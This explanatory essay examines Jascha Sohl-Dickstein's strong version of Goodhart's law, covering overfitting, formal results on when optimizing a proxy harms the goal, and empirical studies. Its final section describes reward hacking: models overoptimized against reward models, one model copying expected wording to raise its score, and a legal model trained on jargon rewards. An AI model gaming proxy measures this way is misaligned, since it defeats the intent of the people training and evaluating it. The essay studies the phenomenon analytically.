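# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein on overfitting and the strong version of Goodhart's law

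## What Sohl-Dickstein argues

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. In machine learning, overfitting happens when a model keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. In a November 2022 blog post, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein treats the two as one phenomenon and adds a stronger claim, that people who optimize a measure well enough will damage the thing they wanted to measure. He thinks this holds for schools, elections and economies as well as for software, and he suggests that machine learning's remedies for overfitting might help in those areas too.

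Sohl-Dickstein finished a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Berkeley in 2012, worked at Google and later moved to the AI company Anthropic. In a short biography, the machine learning conference ICLR credits him with inventing diffusion models, which generate images by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. Quanta Magazine (2023) explains the idea through the physics of ink spreading in water.

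### Proxies and overfitting

Sohl-Dickstein's post starts with a task from his own field. He has built a model that labels images (cat, dog, frog, truck) and wants to show that it labels them well. His goal is accuracy on the test data, a standard collection of images that the model never sees while it learns. Training on those images would be cheating, so he trains the model on a separate collection, the training data.

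He also has to replace accuracy with a different score during training. Accuracy counts right answers, and a tiny adjustment to the model usually doesn't change that count. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works by making tiny adjustments, so an unchanged count doesn't show which adjustments would help. He therefore trains on a smoother score, which improves whenever the model puts more probability on the correct label. The training images and the smoother score are both proxies, which are measurable stand-ins that he optimizes in place of the goal.

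At first, test accuracy improves along with the training score, because the two collections of images have a lot in common. Eventually, as Sohl-Dickstein puts it, training exhausts the usable similarity between proxy and goal. After that, the model can raise its training score only by learning quirks of the training images, perhaps that most of the trucks are under grey skies. These quirks don't help with new images, so test accuracy stops improving while the training score continues to rise.

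### From Goodhart's law to the strong version

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary statistics as targets and those statistics had lost their meaning. Goodhart (2006) kept the original wording when he applied the law to the euro area: any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is closely linked to machine learning because, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out, deep learning is by definition a process in which a measure is the target.

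Under the usual version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A school's exam results, for example, can stop being a useful guide for inspectors even if the pupils learn as much as before. Under Sohl-Dickstein's strong version, the pupils would learn less. Once people effectively optimize a measure that has become a target, he writes, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse".

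"Worse" can mean several things here. Suppose a school starts optimizing test scores when its pupils' real skills stand at 50 on some ideal scale, and skills first rise to 70. If skills then stay at 70 while scores keep climbing, progress toward the goal has stalled. If skills fall to 60, they have declined from their peak, but the pupils are still better off than when the policy began. If skills fall to 40, the policy has done net harm.

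Sohl-Dickstein takes the ordinary law to mean that the goal stops improving. His formal statement of the strong version, that the thing measured "will grow worse", requires only a decline. But in explaining it he goes further and says the goal will end up "much worse than if you had done nothing at all", which is net harm. In machine learning, he writes, the goal often diverges towards infinity, meaning that the error on new data grows without limit. He is less consistent about how often any of this happens. He opens the post by saying that greater efficiency can "sometimes" lead to worse outcomes, and in a note near the end he falls back on the milder pattern of improvement followed by worsening. Net harm is his boldest claim and the hardest to establish, because it requires a reliable measurement of the goal from before the optimization started.

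Sohl-Dickstein thought the phenomenon lacked a name, and within three days readers had sent him several related concepts, including "overoptimization", a term he liked. The worry that measurement can harm what it measures is older still. Strathern described university audit as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later distinguished a weak law, under which over-optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed.

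### Three measurements and a parabola

A small example shows how a better fit can make predictions worse. Suppose the true value of y is 1 for every x. Someone measures y at x = −1, 0 and 1 and gets 2, 0 and 2, so every measurement is off by 1. The goal is a rule that predicts the true y. The proxy is the rule's mean squared error on the three measurements, which is all the person fitting the rule can see.

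The starting rule predicts 0 everywhere, which represents having done nothing. The best constant prediction is 4/3, the average of the measurements. The parabola 2x² passes through all three points.

| Prediction | Mean squared error on the three measurements (proxy) | Squared error against the truth at x = 3 | Average squared error against the truth from x = −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 1 | 1 |
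| 4/3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2x² | 0 | 289 | 0.47 |

Moving from 0 to 4/3 improves both the proxy and the goal. Moving on to the parabola makes the proxy perfect, but the parabola predicts 18 at x = 3, where the true value is 1. The squared error there is 289, up from 1 at the start, so the net effect is harmful. This happens because the parabola fits the measurement errors and extrapolates from them.

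The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of x = 3, which lies outside the measured range, where no data constrain the curve and a parabola climbs quickly. Inside the measured range, the same curve has an average squared error of 0.47, which is worse than the constant but better than the starting rule. The parabola does worse than the starting rule everywhere outside the measured range and nowhere inside it. Other curves can also swing badly between data points, so the harm will not always be confined to points outside the range.

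*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates one form of Goodhart's law to this contrast between interpolation and extrapolation. A proxy may appear to work well under weak optimization and then fail, often with little warning, when stronger optimization reaches a very different domain.

### Why the goal would fall

Sohl-Dickstein argues that overfitting depends on a model's capacity, meaning how complex a pattern it can fit. In his account, overfitting is worst when capacity closely matches the complexity of the proxy task. A weak model makes too little progress on the proxy to reach the point where further progress stops helping the goal. A very strong model can master the proxy without affecting its behavior elsewhere, while a model in between can master it only by behaving in extreme ways everywhere else.

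To illustrate, he fits three models to the same ten points on a graph. Each model is a weighted sum of fixed, randomly chosen functions, and its parameters are the weights. The model with 4 parameters cannot pass through all ten points, so its fit is a smooth curve near them. The model with 10 parameters passes through every point but varies wildly away from them. The model with 10,000 parameters also passes through every point, but its curve is smooth between them. Ten weights generally allow exactly one perfect fit, which may be contorted, while 10,000 weights allow infinitely many, including smooth ones.

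The picture makes the mechanism plausible, but it also counts against the strong version as he words it. The largest model optimizes its proxy perfectly and the goal does not collapse, so in his demonstration effective optimization causes harm only when capacity also falls in a bad range. He loosely defines that range as a number of parameters within "a few orders of magnitude" of the number of training examples. Ten thousand parameters is three orders of magnitude above ten training examples, which puts his largest model at the edge of that range or inside it. He acknowledges that small, matched and very large models overfit in different ways, and that a whole subfield studies how, but he maintains that the pattern of the goal improving for a while and then worsening holds broadly.

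He also rejects a competing explanation, "Goodhart's curse", which is the closest existing idea he knows of. Its mechanism comes from the optimizer's curse, a result in decision analysis. The proxy M is the sum of the goal G and a discrepancy ξ, so M = G + ξ. Someone who picks the option with the highest M out of a great many will tend to choose one with an unusually high ξ, because a positive discrepancy raises M just as much as real merit does. The more options they search through, the larger the discrepancy they should expect in the one they pick.

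Sohl-Dickstein accepts that this explains why the gap between proxy and goal widens, but objects that the goal need not fall as the gap widens. If a search raises M from 10 to 20 while ξ grows from 0 to 6, the gap widens by 6, but G still rises from 10 to 14. G falls only if ξ grows by more than M does, and the optimizer's curse doesn't explain why it would. In his view, the curse therefore explains Goodhart's law but not the strong version. The objection is sound, but it also means that his own account has to explain why G would fall. He describes matched capacity as only one common cause, and he calls the wider understanding "both incomplete and actively changing".

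### Social examples and the fear about AI

Sohl-Dickstein extends the strong version beyond curve fitting to society, through a list of examples he calls "possibly facile". In education, the goal is to teach children well and the proxy is their performance on standardized tests, which the United States wrote into law with the No Child Left Behind Act. Schools respond by drilling the kinds of question that appear on the test, and neglect the underlying skills. In science, some institutions pay researchers a cash bonus for every publication, and he links this to trivial or incorrect papers, collusion between authors and reviewers, and "paper mills" that mass-produce papers. Popular support is a proxy for good leadership, but it can favour leaders whose real expertise is in manipulating opinion. Access to nutrient-rich food is a proxy for a healthy population, and he names an obesity epidemic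 as the result.

These examples are easy to recognize, and they show proxies diverging from goals, but they are much weaker evidence of net harm. Sohl-Dickstein names a bad result in each case but does not track the goal from its starting level through its peak to its current level, so a reader cannot tell whether it stalled, declined from its peak, or fell below where it started. In the food example, net harm would mean that people with plentiful food are less healthy than people who went without, and widespread obesity does not establish that.

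His fear about AI builds on the same idea. He expects AI to make almost every task more efficient within a very short time, and many of those tasks serve proxies. Society would then face many unrelated side effects at once, while the same disruption made it harder for people to cooperate on solutions.

He developed this argument in September 2023, in a list of AI risks that also includes targeted manipulation, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. He expects AI to do far more good than harm overall. His main example is the American presidency. Candidates pursue the 270 Electoral College votes needed to win, and democracy works to the extent that this proxy lines up with choosing people who will govern well. As campaigns get more efficient, the contest selects more narrowly for skill at reaching 270, and he expects lying, sabotage of rivals' good policies and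 damage to the electoral system itself. He argues that many parts of society rely on the *inefficient* pursuit of proxies. A campaign that cannot tailor its message to each voter, for example, still has some reason to offer policies that most voters would like. AI could make many institutions more efficient at pursuing their proxies at the same time, and he expects those institutions to break down together.

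The 2022 post also includes the best-known AI disaster story, in which an AI-run factory told to make paperclips converts the solar system into them. In the 2023 list, Sohl-Dickstein rates risks from superhuman pursuit of a misaligned objective as improbable, though potentially severe and worth taking seriously. The two positions are consistent because the strong version of Goodhart's law describes what happens if something optimizes a proxy effectively, and he doubts that a very intelligent machine would pursue any single objective so steadily. His institutional scenario doesn't require such a machine, because people and organizations already pursue proxies and AI makes them better at it.

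This doubt stems from a view he set out in March 2023, that smarter agents behave less coherently. In a survey he describes as a pilot, one group of his scientific peers ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, tested the idea on AI models from 2025. The longer the models reasoned, the more of their error came from inconsistency rather than steady bias. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest. Those tasks had well-specified targets, however, and he and his co-authors worry that where the training objective poorly matches what people intend, that mismatch would come to dominate the errors of more capable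 models.

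## The rival view that harm depends on conditions

Sohl-Dickstein treats damage to the goal as the normal result of optimizing a proxy well. Attempts to formalize Goodhart's law mathematically have produced a rival view, that further optimization harms the goal only under particular conditions and otherwise helps or, at worst, achieves nothing. In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth looked for a simple model in which optimizing something close to the real goal gives worse results than not optimizing at all. He found this "surprisingly non-trivial" given how common Goodhart's law is in the real world.

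### Errors that are independent of the goal

The obvious candidate is the sum M = G + ξ, where the discrepancy ξ is independent of the goal G. The proxy's error on an option is then unrelated to how good the option is. Suppose G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances (a measure of spread) of 1 and 0.25. The variance of M is then 1.25, and the goal accounts for 80% of it, so each extra point of M brings on average 0.8 of G and 0.2 of discrepancy. An option that scores 5 on the proxy is worth 4 on average, and an option that scores 10 is worth 8. The average gap between proxy and goal doubles from 1 to 2, but the option that scores 10 is still the better choice.

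El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options does fall towards zero in this example, though extremely slowly. These options all have nearly the same M, so the remaining differences in G between them are mostly luck. The proxy becomes a poor way to rank the top options, even though they keep getting better as a group.

Other distributions of the discrepancy give different results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimization as keeping only the options whose M exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. With a threshold of 5, a good option with G = 1 needs a discrepancy of more than 4, while a worthless option with G = 0 needs more than 5. The table shows how many times more likely the good option is than the worthless one to exceed each threshold.

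| Shape of the discrepancy | Bar at 2 | Bar at 5 | Bar at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, variance 1 | 7 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to x^−3.5 from x = 1 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

When errors follow a bell curve, large ones are so rare that raising the bar screens out worthless options more and more thoroughly. A power law has a heavy tail, so extreme errors are much more common. Once the bar is high enough, almost every option that clears it does so because of a huge error, and a difference of 1 in real merit hardly matters. With an exponential distribution, which falls exactly between the two, the good option's advantage stays the same however high the bar goes.

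These three patterns determine what happens to a goal that cannot exceed some maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an option picked at random is worth 0.5 on average. With an exponential discrepancy, the expected goal climbs and then levels off, at about 0.9 if the average discrepancy is 0.1. With a power-law discrepancy, the expected goal climbs, then declines sharply, and finally returns to 0.5.

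It cannot drop below 0.5, however heavy the tail. A better option always needs less luck than a worse one to reach the same score, so as long as luck is independent of merit, the options that reach it are on average at least as good as the whole pool. The decline therefore causes no net harm. An employer who hires only the top scorers on a test with very large errors may do no better on average than by hiring at random, but will do no worse.

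The decline still loses the gains that milder selection would have made. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for avoiding the decline when the discrepancy between proxy and goal has a heavy tail. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all the options, selecting a smaller share of them than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The smallest share the rule supports is about the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

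No degree of selectivity does any damage in the bell-curve example, even though its correlation of 0.89 is almost the same as in the first of these cases. A correlation measured on ordinary options therefore gives little indication of how selective one can safely be. That depends on the tail, where people have little data because extreme cases are rare by definition.

The goal's own tail matters too. If it is heavier than the discrepancy's, the highest-scoring options score well mostly because of merit, and M becomes an excellent guide at the top. If the discrepancy's tail is much heavier, the goal eventually declines, but this may happen only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the decline starts only when about one option in four million is selected. For a log-normal discrepancy, whose tail is heavier than an exponential's and lighter than a power law's,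 their numerical computations suggest that the goal rises, falls and then rises again past its first peak. They warn that these computations may be unreliable.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Net harm becomes possible when the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this with an example in which the best options are worth 0 and the rest have negative values, with no lower limit. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking the proxy's average error and spread would reveal no problem. Only the tail differs, being slightly heavier for worse options. As the minimum proxy score rises, the options that meet it increasingly come from the worse ones, where extreme errors are most common, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

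El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions will change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 possible settings of the system, the designers' measure of user satisfaction has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting that scores highest on the measure produces a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting produces 56,539. They don't consider the simulation compelling evidence about real systems because it is so simple. But it shows a plausible source of dependence, since a system that changes its users also changes the error in its designers' measure.

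Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy is not enough to cause harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) keep the bell curves but let G and ξ be positively or negatively correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal still rises without limit, and the correlation changes only the rate. With the variances of 1 and 0.25 used above, a covariance of 0.4 lowers the gain in G per point of M from 0.8 to about 0.68, and a covariance of −0.4 raises it to about 1.33. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the proxy loses its correlation with the goal at high proxy values while the goal keeps improving.

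Their harmful example combines dependence with a heavy tail. The goal is never negative and averages 1 without optimization, and large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is close to zero. When M exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and b sets how fast the discrepancy's tail thins out. With η = 1 and b = 3, this approximation gives 0.01 at m = 10. The exact value is nearer 0.14, because a few options still exceed the threshold because their goal value is high. Both values are far enough below 1 to count as severe net harm. The approximation is meant for very high thresholds, and by m = 20 it agrees with the exact value at about 0.0025.

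The example also shows that a lighter tail can be worse than a heavier one. Raising b from 3 to 4 makes the discrepancy's tail lighter, but with the bar at m = 30 it cuts the expected goal from about 0.001 to about 0.00004. Here, a lighter tail means that a discrepancy of a given size implies an even lower goal.

These papers use the word "strong" in different ways, which makes their results easy to misread as support for Sohl-Dickstein. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when the measure M and the goal G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong when the goal falls toward its lowest possible value. If the goal climbs from 0.5 and then falls back to 0.5, the case is strong by the first definition but weak by the second. It satisfies Sohl-Dickstein's formal statement but not his bolder claim of net harm.

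Overfitting seems to belong with the dependent cases. In the earlier example, the same bend in the parabola caused both its perfect score and its bad predictions. That would explain why someone who works in machine learning sees harm so often, but nobody has yet developed this kind of analysis into a theory of overfitting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list this as an open problem, partly because it is unclear what pool of possible models training should be treated as choosing from.

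### Values that the proxy leaves out

Optimizing a proxy can also cause harm without any random error. Wentworth illustrates this with the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines affects value only by increasing the number, so the number of nails is a good proxy for decisions about machines. Changing the mould affects both number and size, so a manager who looks only at the number will choose a mould that is too small.

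Even this doesn't guarantee harm. A factory that began with a random mould might be making giant useless nails, and a smaller mould would improve both the number of nails and their size. Wentworth answers that real organizations don't start at random. They have usually made all the easy improvements and can now improve one thing only by giving up some of another, which economists call Pareto optimality. From there, improving the proxy further must damage something else. The overall result may still be good for a while, for instance if perfectionism had led the factory to make too few nails, but eventually the losses outweigh the gains.

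Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build a general model of this kind. People care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. In one example, a recommendation system's value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100.

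Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system optimizes only the proxy, which is revenue and engagement. Moving attention towards them helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

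Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could raise the proxy further by reducing that attribute. They also prove that optimization will eventually push value below any given level if two conditions hold. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Cases that meet the first condition typically have diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more to obtain.

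The philosopher Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that net harm depends largely on the second of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions. He imagines a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. Value is x + y, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a value of about 4.25. This is a net harm if the world started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a small improvement if it started at (2, 2), with a value of 4, because beauty could then fall by only 2. The first condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

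Neth also points out that this condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can do damage even when value has a lower limit. He proposes a replacement condition that he finds plausible. Optimizing a proxy will eventually leave things worse than they started if some attribute the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting one. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the start at (2, 2) does not. The replacement applies only to the long run and does not show how soon the damage arrives.

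Another limitation makes the model more pessimistic. It assumes that a platform can earn as much revenue without a healthy community as with one. When neglected values support the measured one, a manager pursuing the proxy has some reason to protect those values. For example, users who feel exploited may leave, which reduces revenue.

Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy could instead include every attribute people care about but give some of them the wrong weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and find that including every attribute does not guarantee safety. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or a few good ones. Some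 proxies that rise with both attributes are still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. More generally, the worst outcome such a proxy can lead to is the worst of the efficient outcomes, those where improving one attribute means giving up some of another.

In another of their models, the proxy agrees closely with human values almost everywhere. They show that however strict the required agreement, some proxy that meets it is still catastrophic. Such a proxy can match human values except in a tiny region around the worst possible state, where it gives a very high score, and a powerful enough optimizer will find that region.

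Cross and colleagues write that not all proxies are catastrophic and that the spiked proxy "is not particularly natural". They prove that dangerous proxies exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Sohl-Dickstein's law makes the stronger claim that effective optimization of a measure will make things worse, and an existence proof cannot support that.

### Overfitting is only one mechanism

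The rival view also questions Sohl-Dickstein's opening comparison. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant argues that proxies fail through at least four mechanisms, which he illustrates with height as a proxy for basketball skill. In the *regressional* type, selecting for height also selects for whatever else separates height from skill, so a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is 6′3″. In the *extremal* type, very high values of the proxy occur in unusual circumstances. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In the *causal* type, someone mistakenly takes up basketball to grow taller. In the *adversarial* type, aspiring players lie about their height.

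The regressional type is the same as the bell-curve case. Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign of the four, and advises anyone facing only this type to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value. He classes many examples of overfitting as extremal, which fits Sohl-Dickstein's description of a model that behaves wildly away from its training data.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the types more formally and stress that in the causal type, optimizing can itself break the link between proxy and goal. For example, someone who chooses a windmill site by its wind speed may build so many windmills there that they slow the wind. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, distinguish three causal structures that can make the proxy and goal diverge when a model learns without accounting for them. The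 most familiar is a hidden factor that influences both.

Garrabrant regards the adversarial type as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and it also best fits Sohl-Dickstein's social examples. Schools that drill pupils for the test, authors who collude with reviewers and politicians who manipulate opinion are all responding to a measure, whereas sampling noise is not. If pupils' marks are unreliable because a test has only ten questions, a test with a hundred will help, but if teachers have found out what the examiners like to ask, a longer test gives them more to drill. Wentworth told a reader who had offered overfitting as a ready-made model of Goodhart's law that most of the usual cures for overfitting are specific to it and don't carry over to problems in management.

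Gaming is no safer than noise despite this difference. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. If the story is true, the bounty did net harm without any overfitting.

In the tail results, net harm requires the discrepancy to depend on the goal, and gaming can also create that dependence. A researcher with nothing to report has the most to gain from a paper mill, because one with good results can earn a publication bonus honestly. The papers with the largest discrepancies may then be those with the least real value, and a university that raises its bonus will attract more of them.

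## Whether goals really get worse in practice

The mathematical results allow every outcome from steady improvement to catastrophe, so we need evidence to know how often goals get worse. Sohl-Dickstein makes a sweeping claim about machine learning, writing that it "mostly doesn't matter what our goal and proxy are", or what kind of model people train. The evidence supports a decline from a peak in many settings, but not all. Net harm is rarer, and the clearest cases involve a very poor proxy or extreme optimization.

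### Ordinary overfitting

Sohl-Dickstein says the goal often diverges towards infinity, but whether it can depends on how the goal is scored. His example began with accuracy, which cannot fall below zero. Log loss, the smoother score he trains on, penalizes confident mistakes heavily and can grow without limit.

Suppose a model that chooses among ten labels starts by giving each a 10% chance. Its accuracy is 10% and its average log loss is 2.3. After long training, it labels 90% of new images correctly and with near certainty, but on the rest it gives the right label a probability of one in a trillion. Its log loss is about 2.8, higher and therefore worse than at the start, even though accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed a milder version in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where log loss on test images got worse late in training while accuracy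 improved.

Model size also matters. Statisticians long expected test error to fall and then rise as models grew. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* that test error can fall again when a model is much larger than it needs to be to fit its training data perfectly. They called this double descent, and the three curves in Sohl-Dickstein's post are a small example of it.

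Linear regression shows how sharp the peak can be. Suppose someone fits p weights to n noisy measurements, using random, normally distributed features, and chooses the smallest weights when many sets fit perfectly. If the noise has a variance of 1, it adds an average of p/(n − p − 1) to the squared error on new data when p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. With 100 measurements, noise adds 0.11 at 10 weights, 10 at 90 weights, 11 at 110 weights and 0.11 again at 1,000 weights. The error peaks when the number of weights is close to the number of measurements, because reproducing the noise there takes huge weights. These figures leave out the error from any real pattern that the model misses.

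In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same shape in modern neural networks, most clearly when some training labels were wrong. They also found that in a large enough network, test error could fall, rise and then fall again during training. Someone who stopped when test error peaked would conclude that optimizing the proxy had damaged the goal, even though optimizing the same proxy for longer would have reversed the damage.

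In recent work on language models trained on limited text, improvement mostly stalls or reverses. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that repeating the training text up to four times was almost as good as having new text, but further repetition helped less and less. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that with a fixed supply of text, more repetition and larger models eventually made the loss on new text worse under standard settings.

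Training a language model on more text can make it worse, even when the text is fresh. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (word fragments). After the same further training to follow instructions, the version trained on more tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, though both were still far better than an untrained model.

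### Test sets that many people reuse

Researchers can also overfit without training on the test data, by trying thousands of models and keeping those that do well on the same test. By 2019 they had been doing this for years with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of existing models on them. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old images.

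The ranking of the models suggests that Goodhart's law didn't cause that gap, though the gap looks like an example of it. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been learning the quirks of the old test, the latest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

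Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on one part of the hidden data. The winner is decided by scores on a second part, which entrants can't see during the competition. The two scores were usually close, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

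These cases don't even show a stall. One likely reason is that a score reveals little about the hidden answers, so people can do little to exploit the test's quirks. A model that trains directly on its proxy gets far more information from it.

### Reward models

The best measurements of the full rise and fall come from reward models, which learn to predict human judgments and then serve as the proxy for training other AI systems. Soon after the post appeared, Leo Gao told Sohl-Dickstein about the main study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgments to trace the whole curve would have been expensive. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices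 and became the proxies. Since the gold model could score any answer cheaply, the researchers could measure the goal while they optimized the proxy.

The simplest optimization method was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Gao and colleagues measured optimization as a distance d from the starting model. This distance is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. They found that the gold score, set to zero at the start, followed the curve d(α − βd), where α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly over-optimization reduces them.

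The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Distance d | Samples needed (n) | Goal relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |
| 5 | 200 billion | −1.25 |

The goal peaks at about 150 samples but doesn't fall below its starting level until past 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. At that point, the goal in this example would have lost a third of its peak gain but would still be well above its starting level. On this curve, the goal returns to its starting level at twice the d where it peaks, so a worse proxy that peaks at 20 samples would begin to do net harm at about 10,000.

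Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can apply much more optimization than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues fitted its results with d(α − β log d), which implies that the true objective returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of around 10 before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

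These experiments support Sohl-Dickstein's view of the curve's shape but contradict his view that the choice of proxy mostly doesn't matter. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimizing against them did less damage to the goal. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, and the larger one had less to gain from optimization.

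Independent bell-curve noise in the proxy could not explain why the goal fell, for the reason given earlier. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. The gold score can also differ from what people want, and the experiment does not measure that error, so real goals could do worse than the gold score suggests.

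Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could deliver. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data allows more optimization, but the returns diminish quickly. If the peak were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

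Their theory also shows how a goal can stall without declining. Suppose each answer's proxy score is the best possible estimate of its true value, given the comparisons collected so far. The average proxy score of the chosen answers then equals their average true value, so choosing answers with higher proxy scores cannot make the goal worse on average. The gains stop when the data can no longer distinguish good answers from better ones. Trained reward models are presumably less well calibrated, particularly on unusual answers, so the goal could still decline.

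Researchers have since disagreed about how general the rise and fall is. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call it "an inevitable property" of a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that their analysis also covers steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions. A simple counterexample is a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, because it still ranks the answers perfectly and so optimizing it does no damage.

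The same paper describes an experiment by Wahi in which the goal neither improved nor got worse. After a change to a model's instructions, its score for matching the expected explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) provide a case of net harm in *Better Call Reward*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to score highly on legal citations, legal jargon and length, then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%.

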